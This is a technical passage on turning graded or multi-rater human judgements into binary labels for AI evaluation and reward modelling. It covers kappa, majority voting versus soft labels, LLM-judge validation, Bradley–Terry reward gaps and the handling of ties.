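Kappa can also mislead when one rater gives every item the same answer, because it is then 0 unless the other rater does the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked whether 100 edited texts had the intended change. One said yes to all 100 and the other to 98, so kappa is 0 even though they agreed on 98 texts. The raters' yes-rates are a good measure of whether the edits had worked, which is mainly what the researchers needed to know.

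Kappa can also be fairly high on a lopsided dataset. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), three experts labelled 200 model responses. They marked about 5% as refusals and agreed 97.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.72, so they could recognise refusals fairly well. On the language of the response, they agreed 99.0% of the time, but kappa was 0.17. Since 99.3% of the 600 labels gave the same answer, only about four gave the less common one, too few to show whether the experts could recognise it.

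### What to report beside a binary agreement figure

The most useful addition is the full two-by-two table of counts, since readers can use it to calculate every measure in this section and see how many cases of the rarer verdict the result depends on.

Both pass rates should be easy to find, because a mismatch between them lowers the maximum possible kappa, as it does for the phi coefficient. If humans pass 80% of answers and a judge passes 50%, agreement cannot exceed 70% and kappa cannot exceed 0.40. Flight and Julious (2015), in *The disagreeable behaviour of the kappa statistic*, recommend considering this maximum, percent agreement and PABAK alongside kappa.

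Reports should also give agreement on passes and on fails separately. In the worked table, when one rater calls an answer high, the other agrees 43% of the time. When one says it isn't high, the other agrees 83% of the time. The overall agreement of 74% doesn't show this difference. The lymphoma study reports the two separately. At the higher cut, its readers agreed 92% of the time on the lower group of scans and 64% on the upper group.

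If graded ratings exist, the report should include the table of all grades, or at least kappa at every cut and one weighted kappa with its weights. As with any binarised result, it should also say how the researchers chose the cut. Agreement between human raters at the same cut is then a fair standard for the judge's kappa.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports several of these figures together. Its main judge had a kappa of 0.60 with blind human reviewers on pass or fail, a correlation of 0.76 with their average scores, and a typical error of 10.8 points. The reviewers' highest and lowest scores for the same solution differed by 23.9 points on average. The judge was neither lenient nor strict overall, as its average score was within 0.01 points of the reviewers'. A reader cannot tell from the kappa alone whether the disagreements came from a badly placed cutoff,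 poor judgement or solutions on which the human reviewers also disagreed.

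## Combining several raters into one binary label

Developers often ask several people to rate the same answer and then combine the ratings into a single pass or fail. The result can depend on whether they binarise before or after combining. Suppose five raters give an answer 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4, and a pass requires at least 4. If the developer binarises each rating and takes a majority vote, the answer passes by three votes to two. If the developer averages the ratings first, the mean is 2.8 and the answer fails.

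### Cutting before or after averaging

The two methods disagree because only the average takes into account how far each rating lies from the cutpoint. Changing both 1s to 3s would leave the vote at three to two but raise the mean to 3.6.

With a cut at 4 on a five-point scale and an odd number of raters, averaging the ratings before applying the cut is never more lenient than a majority vote. If most raters give a 3 or less, the others can't give more than a 5, so the mean stays below 4. With a cut at 2, averaging can be much more lenient. Ratings of 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5 have a mean of 2.6 and pass, although three of the five raters gave the lowest score. With a cut at 5, a single 4 makes the average fail.

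With an odd number of raters, binarising the median rating gives the same label as binarising each rating and taking a majority vote, because the median reaches the cutpoint exactly when most of the ratings do.

The table compares the methods on five sets of ratings, with a cut at 4:

| Ratings | Majority vote | Mean | Cut on the mean | Share of raters at 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 | Pass | 2.8 | Fail | 0.6 |
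| 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 | Pass | 3.6 | Fail | 0.6 |
| 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 | Pass | 4.0 | Pass | 0.6 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | Pass | 4.0 | Pass | 1.0 |
| 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | Fail | 2.8 | Fail | 0.0 |

The share in the last column can serve as a soft label, a training target between 0 and 1 rather than a 0 or a 1. It preserves disagreement about whether the answer passes, which is lost in a majority vote, but not severity, because a 1 and a 3 both count as fails. The mean rating reflects severity but not disagreement. The first and last answers both average 2.8, although the raters were split on one and almost unanimous on the other. Cutting the mean into a binary label lets severity affect the verdict, but the label preserves neither severity nor disagreement.

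Only the full distribution, meaning the number of raters who chose each category, preserves both. A developer can calculate all the other columns from it. The distribution still omits who gave each rating, which matters when groups of raters disagree.

Majority votes also make pass rates depend on the number of raters. Suppose 60% of a large pool of raters would pass each of a chatbot's answers. The average soft label would be about 0.60 for any panel size. Under majority voting, about 68% of the answers would pass with panels of five and 98% with panels of 101. A single answer's soft label is imprecise, though, with a standard error of 0.22 for a panel of five.

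### When a majority outvotes a group

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected enough ratings per item to show the disagreement that a majority label can hide. They used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. After unreliable raters were removed, 104 remained, all in the United States. Each had rated every conversation by answering 16 safety questions with "yes", "no" or "unsure". A rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any question. Just over 60% of these verdicts were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

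Safety experts labelled the same conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of cases. In 30% of all conversations, the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe, while in 4% it was the other way round. Using majority votes instead of expert labels would therefore lower the share of conversations labelled unsafe by 26 percentage points. The crowd wasn't necessarily wrong, since the experts also write the rating guidelines and may apply stricter rules than most people. But a majority label of "safe" doesn't show whether 5% or 45% of the raters called the conversation unsafe.

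Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, examine one of these conversations in detail. A person suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The gaps were smaller by gender (61% of women and 55% of men) and by age (67% of raters from Generation X or older and 55% of those from Generation Z).

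The majority label for this conversation is "unsafe", but most annotation projects use only three to five raters per conversation, according to Aroyo and colleagues. If larger pools were split the same way, a panel of five Black raters would call the conversation unsafe 84% of the time and a panel of five White raters 25% of the time. A random panel of five from the 104 raters would have no Black raters 28% of the time and a Black majority only 7% of the time.

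A majority label can also hide a minority's judgement when the panel is very large. If 16 of the 23 Black raters had called a conversation unsafe and everyone else had called it safe, the majority label would be "safe". A soft label would show that 15% of the raters called it unsafe, but only a breakdown by group would show that they included most of the Black raters.

Even before they are combined, these verdicts don't record severity. A rater who notices a mildly biased remark and one who sees a serious danger both answer "yes". The experts graded harm separately, from "benign" to "extreme", but a developer who has only the raters' yes/no answers can't give more weight to the more serious objections.

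The order of operations matters here too, because each rater answers several questions. Suppose 20% of raters find a conversation harmful, a different 20% find it biased and another 20% find it misleading. If each rater's answers are combined first, with any problem counting as "unsafe", 60% of raters give an "unsafe" verdict and the majority label is "unsafe". Taking a majority vote on each question first gives three "safe" labels, so the conversation is labelled "safe" overall.

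Homan and colleagues modelled how ratings varied between groups in a larger set of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, treating "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe" as an ordinal scale. They found that combinations of rater characteristics affected the ratings, and that the combined effects of ethnicity and gender were especially strong among South Asian and East Asian women. Raters of every ethnic group responded to how harmful a conversation was, but Indigenous and South Asian raters were particularly sensitive to it. Only ten raters identified as Indigenous, so the estimate for that group is less certain. The ordinal coding assumes that "unsure" lies between the other two answers, which is doubtful if some raters chose "unsure" because they couldn't understand the conversation.

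A developer can protect minority judgements by rejecting an answer even when fewer than half of the raters object, but this makes the label more sensitive to mistaken objections. If each of five raters wrongly objects to a harmless answer 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote rejects about 1% of harmless answers, while a rule that requires only one objection rejects about 41%.

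### Error, different views and unclear questions

Whether a majority vote is a good summary depends on why the raters disagree. It works well when they disagree because of careless errors. If five raters judge whether an answer is correct, and each is right 80% of the time independently of the others, the majority is right 94% of the time. If raters disagree because they have different views about what is offensive, adding more raters only gives a more precise estimate of which view is more common. If the question is unclear, raters may interpret it differently, and the developer should rewrite it before collecting more ratings.

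Careless raters are the easiest to find. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously quickly or giving every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues also looked for raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, but inspected their answers before removing anyone. Removing raters for disagreement alone would also exclude people with sincere but uncommon views. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that, even after screening, they need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from noise.

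A developer could also ask some raters to judge the same items again a few weeks later. Careless ratings should often change, while ratings that reflect settled views should mostly stay the same. Differences between groups of raters are more likely to reflect their views than individual mistakes if the same differences recur across many similar items.

Developers can find unclear questions by letting raters flag them. In *ORCA*, Sedláček, Barahona and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate answers to questions about audio recordings from 1 (incorrect) to 5 (correct). Raters could also flag an incomplete question, a wrong reference answer, an inadequate explanation or an ambiguous case. After reviewing the flags for two of their benchmarks, the researchers discarded 3,150 ratings, or 32% of the total. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for any number of raters, was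 0.59 for the discarded ratings and 0.82 for the rest. A majority vote on the discarded items would have produced labels that looked as reliable as any others, despite these problems.

### Testing automated judges against a single label

Sometimes a single rater considers more than one answer reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can lead developers to choose the wrong automated judge. The paper distinguishes between a forced choice, in which the rater picks one option, and a response set, in which the rater picks every option they consider reasonable.

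Suppose human raters and a judge both rate 40 of 100 chatbot outputs as ambiguous, meaning either "toxic" or "not toxic" would be reasonable, and they agree on the other 60. When forced to choose one label for the 40 ambiguous outputs, the humans choose "not toxic" and the judge chooses "toxic". Their measured agreement is only 60%, although their ratings match when both labels are allowed. A second judge that rates none of the outputs as ambiguous and labels all 40 "not toxic" would have 100% agreement with the humans, although its ratings differ more from theirs when both labels are allowed.

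Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version with eight models, describes the design in detail. The tasks covered qualities such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity, with at least three human ratings per item. Each model rated every item ten times in both formats, forced choice and response set. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated the missing response sets. They varied the probability that a person who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, over the range they had measured in the models. For the fluency of summaries, the models' probabilities ranged from 0.10 to 0.53.

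The researchers then selected the best judge according to each of several agreement measures and tested how well it could decide which outputs to block and estimate how many had a given property. They counted an output as having the property if the share of raters who would accept that label reached a threshold, and they tried a range of thresholds. Civil Comments, a toxicity dataset, uses a threshold of half, but a developer worried about minority views could choose a lower one.

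Guerdan and colleagues report in the final version that judges selected with the usual forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The earlier version shows that how ratings are combined also matters. Measures that reduced each item to one label, including Cohen's kappa, selected worse judges even when few people would have accepted a second option. The best measure that compared the full distributions of forced choices did almost as well as response sets until the simulated probability of accepting a second option reached about 0.2 to 0.3. A developer with old forced-choice data can therefore often choose a better judge just by keeping the share of raters who chose each option.

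Keeping the shares doesn't always help. In the fluency task, another measure that compared distributions ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo increased the error in that estimate by 28 percentage points.

Developers may not need to collect response sets for every item. Guerdan and colleagues found that 100 pairs of forced-choice ratings and response sets were enough to correct most of the problem in the remaining data. They also recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option to yes/no questions. A developer who later merged "maybe" with "no" would lose the benefit of the added option.

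The study's main weakness is that it simulated the human response sets. The simulation also assumed that a person was equally likely to accept the second option for every item in a task, although some items are clearly more ambiguous than others. The 31% figure is a worst case under these assumptions, and the typical loss with real response sets could be quite different.

### Predicting the whole distribution of ratings

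A model can also learn from all the ratings of an answer without reducing them to one label. ORCA, the system that Sedláček and colleagues trained on their audio ratings, predicts how people would rate the correctness of an answer. It reads the question, a reference answer, an explanation and the answer to be judged, all as text. The researchers trained three versions:

- The multinomial version predicts a probability for each of the five ratings and ignores their order.
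- The Beta version predicts a smooth distribution between the lowest and highest ratings. Its two parameters can describe a consensus or two opposing camps.
- The Bernoulli version predicts only the average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Despite its name, the Bernoulli version doesn't use binarised ratings. Its target is the mean rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For the ratings 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4, the target would be (2.8 − 1) / 4 = 0.45, whereas the share of ratings at or above 4 is 0.6. Only the target reflects how low the two low ratings are.

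The table compares the versions built on Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The correlations are rank correlations between the predicted and average human ratings. The new benchmark contains 1,240 answers to questions not used in training.

| Model | Correlation, familiar benchmarks | Correlation, new benchmark | Average error, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA, Bernoulli (average only) | 0.912 | 0.849 | 7.8% |
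| ORCA, multinomial | 0.912 | 0.845 | 7.8% |
| ORCA, Beta | 0.909 | 0.828 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.900 | 0.839 | 8.9% |

The multinomial version, which learned the full distribution of ratings, predicted the average about as well as the version trained only to predict the average. The small gap on the new benchmark is within the variation between training runs. The comparison doesn't show how much training on pass/fail labels would have reduced accuracy, because no version used them.

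Predicting a distribution is useful because it also estimates disagreement between raters. Sedláček and colleagues give an example of two answers with similar average ratings. One listed two of the three instruments in a recording and received ratings of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. The other tried to explain why a recording was funny and received 1, 3, 3 and 5. The variance of the ratings was 0.3 for the first answer and 2.7 for the second. ORCA predicted variances of 0.4 and 1.7, which correctly ranked the second answer as more contentious but understated the difference.

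To test this more widely, the researchers held out the answers of eight audio models from training and compared the predicted variance with the actual variance among human raters. The correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.74 and was statistically significant for seven of the eight models. They used only answers with at least three human ratings, but a variance calculated from as few as three ratings is very imprecise, which probably explains some of the mismatch. The raters were mainly speech researchers and students, so their disagreements may not match those of the wider public.

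ORCA also predicted more disagreement on faulty questions. On the new benchmark, its median predicted variance was 0.59 for the 136 questions that the researchers had excluded because of flags or missing ratings, and 0.38 for the other 248. Developers can therefore use the prediction to choose which questions to review. But a high variance could mean either that a question is badly written or that people sincerely disagree about the answer, and a developer has to read the question or ask the raters to find out which.

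## What a reward model learns from binary preference labels

A reward model can learn the same rewards from binary preference labels as from graded ones, but it needs more comparisons. Under the proportional odds model with four evenly used grades, matching the precision of 100 graded comparisons takes 125 binary ones when the two responses are equally good and about 280 when one is far better. The reward model can learn the size of a preference from binary labels only if raters sometimes disagree, and the learned rewards can be wrong if a developer mishandles ties or trains on majority votes.

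### The loss and its gradient

To fit a reward model, a developer adjusts its parameters to make a loss as small as possible. For one comparison, the Bradley–Terry loss is

loss = −log σ(g)

where g is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. Since σ(g) is the probability that the model gives to the rater's actual choice, the loss is small when that probability is high. It is 0.05 at a gap of 3, 0.69 at a gap of 0 and 3.05 at a gap of −3.

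The slope of the loss, called the gradient, determines how hard a comparison pushes the two rewards apart. Its size is

push = 1 − σ(g)

Under the standard logistic loss, the size of the gradient with respect to the reward gap (the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's) equals the probability that the model gave to the response the rater rejected. It is 0.95 at a gap of −3, 0.50 at 0, 0.27 at 1 and 0.05 at 3.

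Neither formula includes the strength of the preference. Suppose a rater finds one answer "much better" than another because the other recommends a dangerous drug dose, and finds an answer in a second pair "slightly better" because it is better worded. If the model scores the two answers in each pair equally, both comparisons produce a gradient of magnitude 0.50 with respect to the score gap. If the model already scores the safer answer 1 point higher but still scores the two answers in the second pair equally, the comparison about wording produces a gradient nearly twice as large as the one about the dose.

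The reward gap between two responses depends on how often raters agree. If a share q of raters prefer A to B, the training loss is lowest when the gap g satisfies σ(g) = q, which gives g = log(q / (1 − q)). For example, if 60% of raters prefer A, the gap is about 0.41.

### What the direction alone can recover

Suppose raters choose among four grades, from "B is much better" to "A is much better", with no tie option. Under the proportional odds model, three thresholds divide the latent preference (the true reward gap plus logistic noise) into these grades. If the middle threshold is zero, a rater favours A if the latent preference is positive and B if it is negative, so the choice between A and B follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

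The outer thresholds don't affect the direction of the preference. One rater may say "much better" at the slightest difference and another may almost never say it, but their binarised choices follow the same formula. This is an advantage of binary labels, because a model of the grades has to allow for such differences between raters.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimising the loss finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real choice probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. A flexible enough reward model recovers the real probabilities in large samples if they follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

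The middle threshold also has to be at zero. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if raters treat the two responses symmetrically, the thresholds must mirror each other around zero, which puts the middle one at zero when there is no tie option. Raters who favour the response they read first break this symmetry. If this shifts the threshold by 0.3, the first response wins 57% of comparisons between equally good responses. Randomising the order removes the systematic advantage and leaves only a slight shrinkage in the learned gap, from a true value of 1 to 0.98.

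Real choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C 80% of the time each. Under the model, the first two rates each imply a reward gap of 1.39, so the gap between A and C should be 2.77, and raters should prefer A to C 94% of the time. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the closest Bradley–Terry model predicts 73% for each of the first two pairs and 87% for A against C, instead of the observed 80%. If the data left out the A–C pairs, the predictions would be 80%, 80% and 94%. The rewards therefore depend on which pairs the developer chose to compare. Grades alone don't solve this, because the ordinal model also assigns each response a single reward.

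### How much precision the grades add

The information formula for logistic scores shows how much precision binarising loses. The table uses thresholds at −1.10, 0 and 1.10, which make the four grades equally common when the responses are equally good. The last column shows how many binary comparisons are needed to match the precision of 100 graded ones.

| True reward gap | Raters who prefer the better response | Information kept by four grades | Information kept by direction | Direction as a share of grades | Binary comparisons needed |
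|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 94% | 75% | 80% | 125 |
| 1 | 73% | 87% | 59% | 68% | 148 |
| 2 | 88% | 63% | 31% | 50% | 202 |
| 3 | 95% | 34% | 14% | 40% | 251 |
| 4 | 98% | 15% | 5% | 36% | 280 |

Grades help most, in relative terms, on clear-cut pairs. At a gap of 4, only 18 of 1,000 raters prefer the worse response, and with binary labels the gap can be estimated only from how rare these exceptions are. Another 34 raters prefer the better response only slightly. Grades separate them from raters with a stronger preference, which gives 52 exceptions to count instead of 18. As the gap grows further, the share of information about its size that binary labels keep falls towards a third.

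The absolute gain in information per comparison is greatest at a gap of just under 2. At larger gaps, even graded comparisons provide little information about the gap's size, because almost everyone gives the top grade. A developer who wants to measure very large gaps would need a grade above "much better".

When one response is clearly better than another, a few binary labels can show which is better but not by how much. At a gap of 3, a single binary label has a 95% chance of identifying the better response, but estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.5 would take roughly 89 labels. At a true gap of zero, it would take 16. With grades, the same precision would take about 35 labels at a gap of 3 and 13 at a gap of zero. The size of the gap can matter less to a developer who only wants to rank responses, and a 2025 theorem identifies conditions in which binary data rank items better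 than graded data.

These calculations assume that the grades reflect the reward gap and that the analyst knows the thresholds. Estimating two or three thresholds from thousands of comparisons reduces precision only slightly. Grades that depend on a rater's mood or habits are a bigger problem and could make the real gain much smaller.

### Where binary data reveal strength

Someone who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes hasn't shown which preference is stronger. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why a reward model trained on binary choices can infer strength only by generalising between comparisons. Strength matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a bold style of answer earns one point more reward than a cautious style nine times in ten, but is terrible the other time. The bold style has the higher average reward only if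 a terrible answer is less than nine points worse than a cautious one. Knowing that people prefer good bold answers to cautious ones, and cautious answers to terrible ones, isn't enough to tell whether the gap is that small.

A reward model can learn the strength of a preference partly from how consistently raters choose, even when each pair has only one label. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs that differ mainly in whether one response has a factual error. If raters choose the accurate response 880 times, the model can learn a reward gap of about 2 for factual errors. If they choose the more concise of two otherwise similar responses 600 times in 1,000, it can learn a gap of 0.4 for concision.

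Pairs that share a response also provide information about the size of reward gaps. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, a Bradley-Terry model assigns each pair a gap of 1. The gap between A and C is then 2, which predicts that 88% would prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared them. These pairs reveal much less when choices are always consistent. If everyone prefers A to B and B to C, the gap between A and C must be larger than either of the other two, but the labels don't show which of those two is larger.

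Pukdee and colleagues find that a reward model learns more efficiently when comparisons are well connected and when reward gaps are larger. Many datasets have only one pair of responses per prompt, so no two pairs share a response. Comparisons in these datasets are connected only because the model generalises from one pair to responses with similar features.

Inconsistent choices are also ambiguous. A 50/50 split could mean that everyone is indifferent or that half the raters strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B. Uneven splits have the same problem. Suppose 80% of raters have a reward gap of 3 in favour of A and the other 20% have a gap of 3 in favour of B. About 77% of choices will favour A, so the model learns a gap of 1.2, although the average gap is 1.8. A population in which everyone has a gap of 1.2 would produce the same binary data.

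Grades could distinguish these two populations. With thresholds at ±1.10, raters in the divided population would call A "much better" 70% of the time and B "much better" 19% of the time. In the uniform population, those figures would be 53% and 9%. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that when raters have different rewards, no algorithm can recover the average reward from binary comparisons for every possible population, even with unlimited data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, similarly cautions that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't solve the problem of combining different people's preferences.

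### Labels that are never contradicted

If every label for a pair favours A, the loss always falls as the gap between A's reward and B's grows. It is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. The best-fitting gap is therefore infinite, whether the raters thought A was slightly better or much better.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) drew attention to this problem. Developers normally penalise a policy for moving too far from a reference policy, usually the model before preference training. If the reward gap between two responses is infinite, the best policy never produces the rejected one, however large the penalty.

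Small samples make the problem more common. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B. Five raters will all choose A 33% of the time, and three raters will do so 51% of the time. With only one rater, the label is always unanimous, and 20% of the time it favours the worse response. In those cases, training a flexible model that memorises each pair would push the gap towards infinity in the wrong direction.

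According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, an explicit reward model gives some protection because developers regularise it, which discourages extreme parameter values, and in practice its reward gaps never become infinite. DPO trains the policy directly and loses this protection, although developers can still stop training early. The researchers' remedy is to train the policy on preference probabilities instead of log-odds. In log-odds, raising a preference from 95% to 98% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 73%. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so fitting unanimous labels no longer requires an infinite reward.

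Later work has mostly accepted the diagnosis and proposed other ways to limit the gap. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) derives the same infinite gap for the rewards implied by a DPO policy, however strong the KL penalty is. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) analyses a reward fit that caps the gap. With a cap of 4, for example, the model can't predict more than about 98% agreement on any pair. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a penalty that guarantees a finite optimum.

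Statisticians knew about this problem before anyone trained a language model on preferences. When a fixed set of items is compared in pairs, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are finite only if the items can't be divided into two groups where one group never loses to the other. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that a version of the model that allows ties needs the same condition, and adds a penalty to the fit when the condition fails.

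A penalty makes the gap finite but can't recover the strength of the preference. If a developer adds (λ/2) × g² to the loss for a pair with a unanimous label, where g is the gap, the gap settles at 1.63 with λ = 0.1 and at 3.36 with λ = 0.01. The dangerous dose and the awkward wording would get the same gap if nothing else in the data distinguished them, and its size would depend on the developer's choice of λ.

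Graded labels only partly prevent reward gaps from growing without limit. If the thresholds between grades are fixed and everyone says A is "slightly better" than B, the best-fitting gap between their rewards is finite, halfway between 0 and the threshold for "much better". If everyone says "much better", the best-fitting gap is still infinite. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the problem can affect every grade when the model also learns the thresholds. If the model puts every training pair in its correct grade, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number greater than 1 lowers the loss. The researchers prevent this with a penalty on the thresholds.

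They also trained a small Llama model on HelpSteer2 with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and tested it on RewardBench, where the better response in each pair is known. It ranked 433 pairs incorrectly, giving the worse response a reward 3.8 higher on average. Some of the gaps reached 20, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means near certainty that the worse response is better. Their ordinal model made 282 errors with an average gap of 0.5. The reduction in errors is meaningful, but the difference in average gap exaggerates how much better calibrated the ordinal model is, because the penalty on its thresholds also keeps all its rewards on a smaller scale.

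### Ties

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties. Developers who let raters declare ties usually either drop the tied pairs or count each tie as half a win for each response. Both methods can distort the reward gap.

A model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967 makes the distortion easy to calculate. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain, Rao and Kupper reasoned that judges can't perceive very small differences. A rater therefore declares a tie when the latent preference lies between −α and α:

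P(A wins) = σ(g − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−g − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

Here g is the true gap, r(A) − r(B). With α = 1 and g = 1, 1,000 comparisons produce on average 500 wins for A, 119 wins for B and 381 ties. Dropping the ties gives log-odds of log(500 / 119) = 1.43, which overstates the gap by 43%. Splitting them evenly gives A 690 wins and B 310, and the resulting log-odds of 0.80 understate the gap by 20%.

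| True gap | Ties | Learned gap, ties dropped | Learned gap, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 38% | 1.43 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 22% | 2.74 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 10% | 3.89 | 2.61 |

Either method of handling ties, used alone, mostly scales all the reward gaps up or down, so it may do little harm if the developer only uses the rewards to rank responses. The scale matters more in policy training, where the reward is weighed against a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Combining two datasets that were built with different methods is also risky, because the same difference in quality could have a reward gap of 1.43 in one and 0.80 in the other.

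Datasets without a tie option can have the same problem. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that a rater who can't tell two responses apart picks one at random when forced to choose. This has the same effect as splitting ties, and they prove that it always shrinks the gap. With α = 1, the gap shrinks by at most 0.43. They point to pairs in an Anthropic dataset where the choice looks arbitrary. In one, a user asks for help with a running routine. The chosen response asks what kind of running they are interested in, and the rejected one asks what kind of program they are looking for. Ten reward models gave this pair an average gap of 0.003.

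Forced choices may not be random, though. The HelpSteer2 annotators often had a consistent preference between responses they had rated equally helpful. If raters who would have declared a tie follow their latent preference when forced to choose, their choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the gap doesn't shrink. In the example with a true gap of 1, they would choose A in 61% of the tied pairs, compared with 50% if they chose at random. A developer could check this by offering a tie and then asking raters which response they would pick if they had to. Liu, Ge and Zhu had no human data with ties and used language models to label them, so their experiments can't show whether people's forced choices are random.

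Dropping ties can also be correct under a different model. Chen and colleagues describe an alternative by Davidson from 1970, in which the odds between the two kinds of win depend only on the rewards:

P(A wins) / P(B wins) = e^g

Under Davidson's model, dropping ties gives exactly the right reward gap. Splitting them evenly between the two responses distorts the gap more than it does under the Rao–Kupper model. If equally good responses tie half the time, splitting halves every gap. As the gap grows, ties become rarer more slowly in Davidson's model. If both models predict 46% ties between equally good responses, Davidson's predicts 27% at a gap of 3 and the Rao–Kupper model predicts 10%.

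Fitting either model to all three outcomes uses the ties. In the Rao–Kupper model, a tie pushes the gap towards zero, and a win pushes it up harder than in the Bradley–Terry model because the gap has to exceed α. When the true gap and α are both 1, the three outcomes keep 82% of the continuous information, while a forced choice that follows the latent preference keeps 59%.

Labelling near-ties as ordinary wins can make a policy worse. Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair, labelling the slightly better one the winner. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO training lowered translation quality and kept the policy closer to the reference policy. This fits the Bradley–Terry formula, since a preference near 50% implies a reward gap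 near zero and so no reason to change the policy. The result supports dropping ties when the only alternative is to treat them as wins.

### Ties in reported win rates

The same choice affects the win rates that developers publish. Suppose two chatbots, X and Y, each face the same rival in 100 comparisons. X wins 50, ties 38 and loses 12, and Y wins 66, ties 10 and loses 24.

| Measure | X | Y | Higher |
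|---|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 50% | 66% | Y |
| Ties split | 69% | 71% | Y |
| Ties dropped | 81% | 73% | X |
| Wins and ties | 88% | 76% | X |

Y wins more often than X but also loses more often. A three-level scale of win, tie and loss can be binarised in two ways, by counting only wins or by counting both wins and ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives the average of the two results. Dropping ties changes the sample, as dropping the 3s from a five-point scale would.

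*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that ties are frequent when people compare chatbots, and that an earlier ranking by Chiang and colleagues counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. It considers the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models as alternatives. As with pass rates, publishing the numbers of wins, losses and ties lets readers choose their own measure.

### Thresholded and sampled labels

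Two binary datasets can look alike but lead to different rewards, depending on how the labels were produced. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A in each of many similar pairs. With sampled labels, one randomly chosen person labels each pair, so about 60% of the labels favour A and the model learns a reward gap of 0.41. With thresholded labels, the developer records only which response more than half of people prefer, so every label favours A and the best-fitting gap is infinite.

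In their work on ordinal feedback, Liu and colleagues prove that any two labelling schemes have the same expected loss if the average label in each equals the share of people who prefer the first response. This holds even if one scheme uses only 0 and 1 and the other has intermediate values. When 80% of people prefer the first response, for example, 80% ones and 20% zeros meet the condition, and so do 60% ones and 40% ties coded as 0.5. Thresholded labels don't meet it, because they would all be 1 and their average would be 1 instead of 0.8.

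The condition also implies that splitting ties is correct only if, in the population whose preferences the developer wants to learn, the people who declare a tie would divide evenly if forced to choose. In the Rao–Kupper example, 61% of these people have a latent preference for A, so coding their ties as 0.5 lowers the average label from 0.73 to 0.69.

A majority vote lies between a sampled label and a fully thresholded one. With panels of five, the reward model learns gaps roughly double the true ones, about 1.95 for a true gap of 1 and 4.25 for a true gap of 2. The vote is usually more reliable than a single rater's choice at showing which response is preferred, but training on it makes the reward model overconfident about what an individual user will prefer. Training on all five choices separately avoids this. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) compares ordinary classifiers fitted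 to every individual label with ones fitted to majority votes. It notes that some widely used image datasets provide only the combined labels, so developers can't always train on the individual ones.

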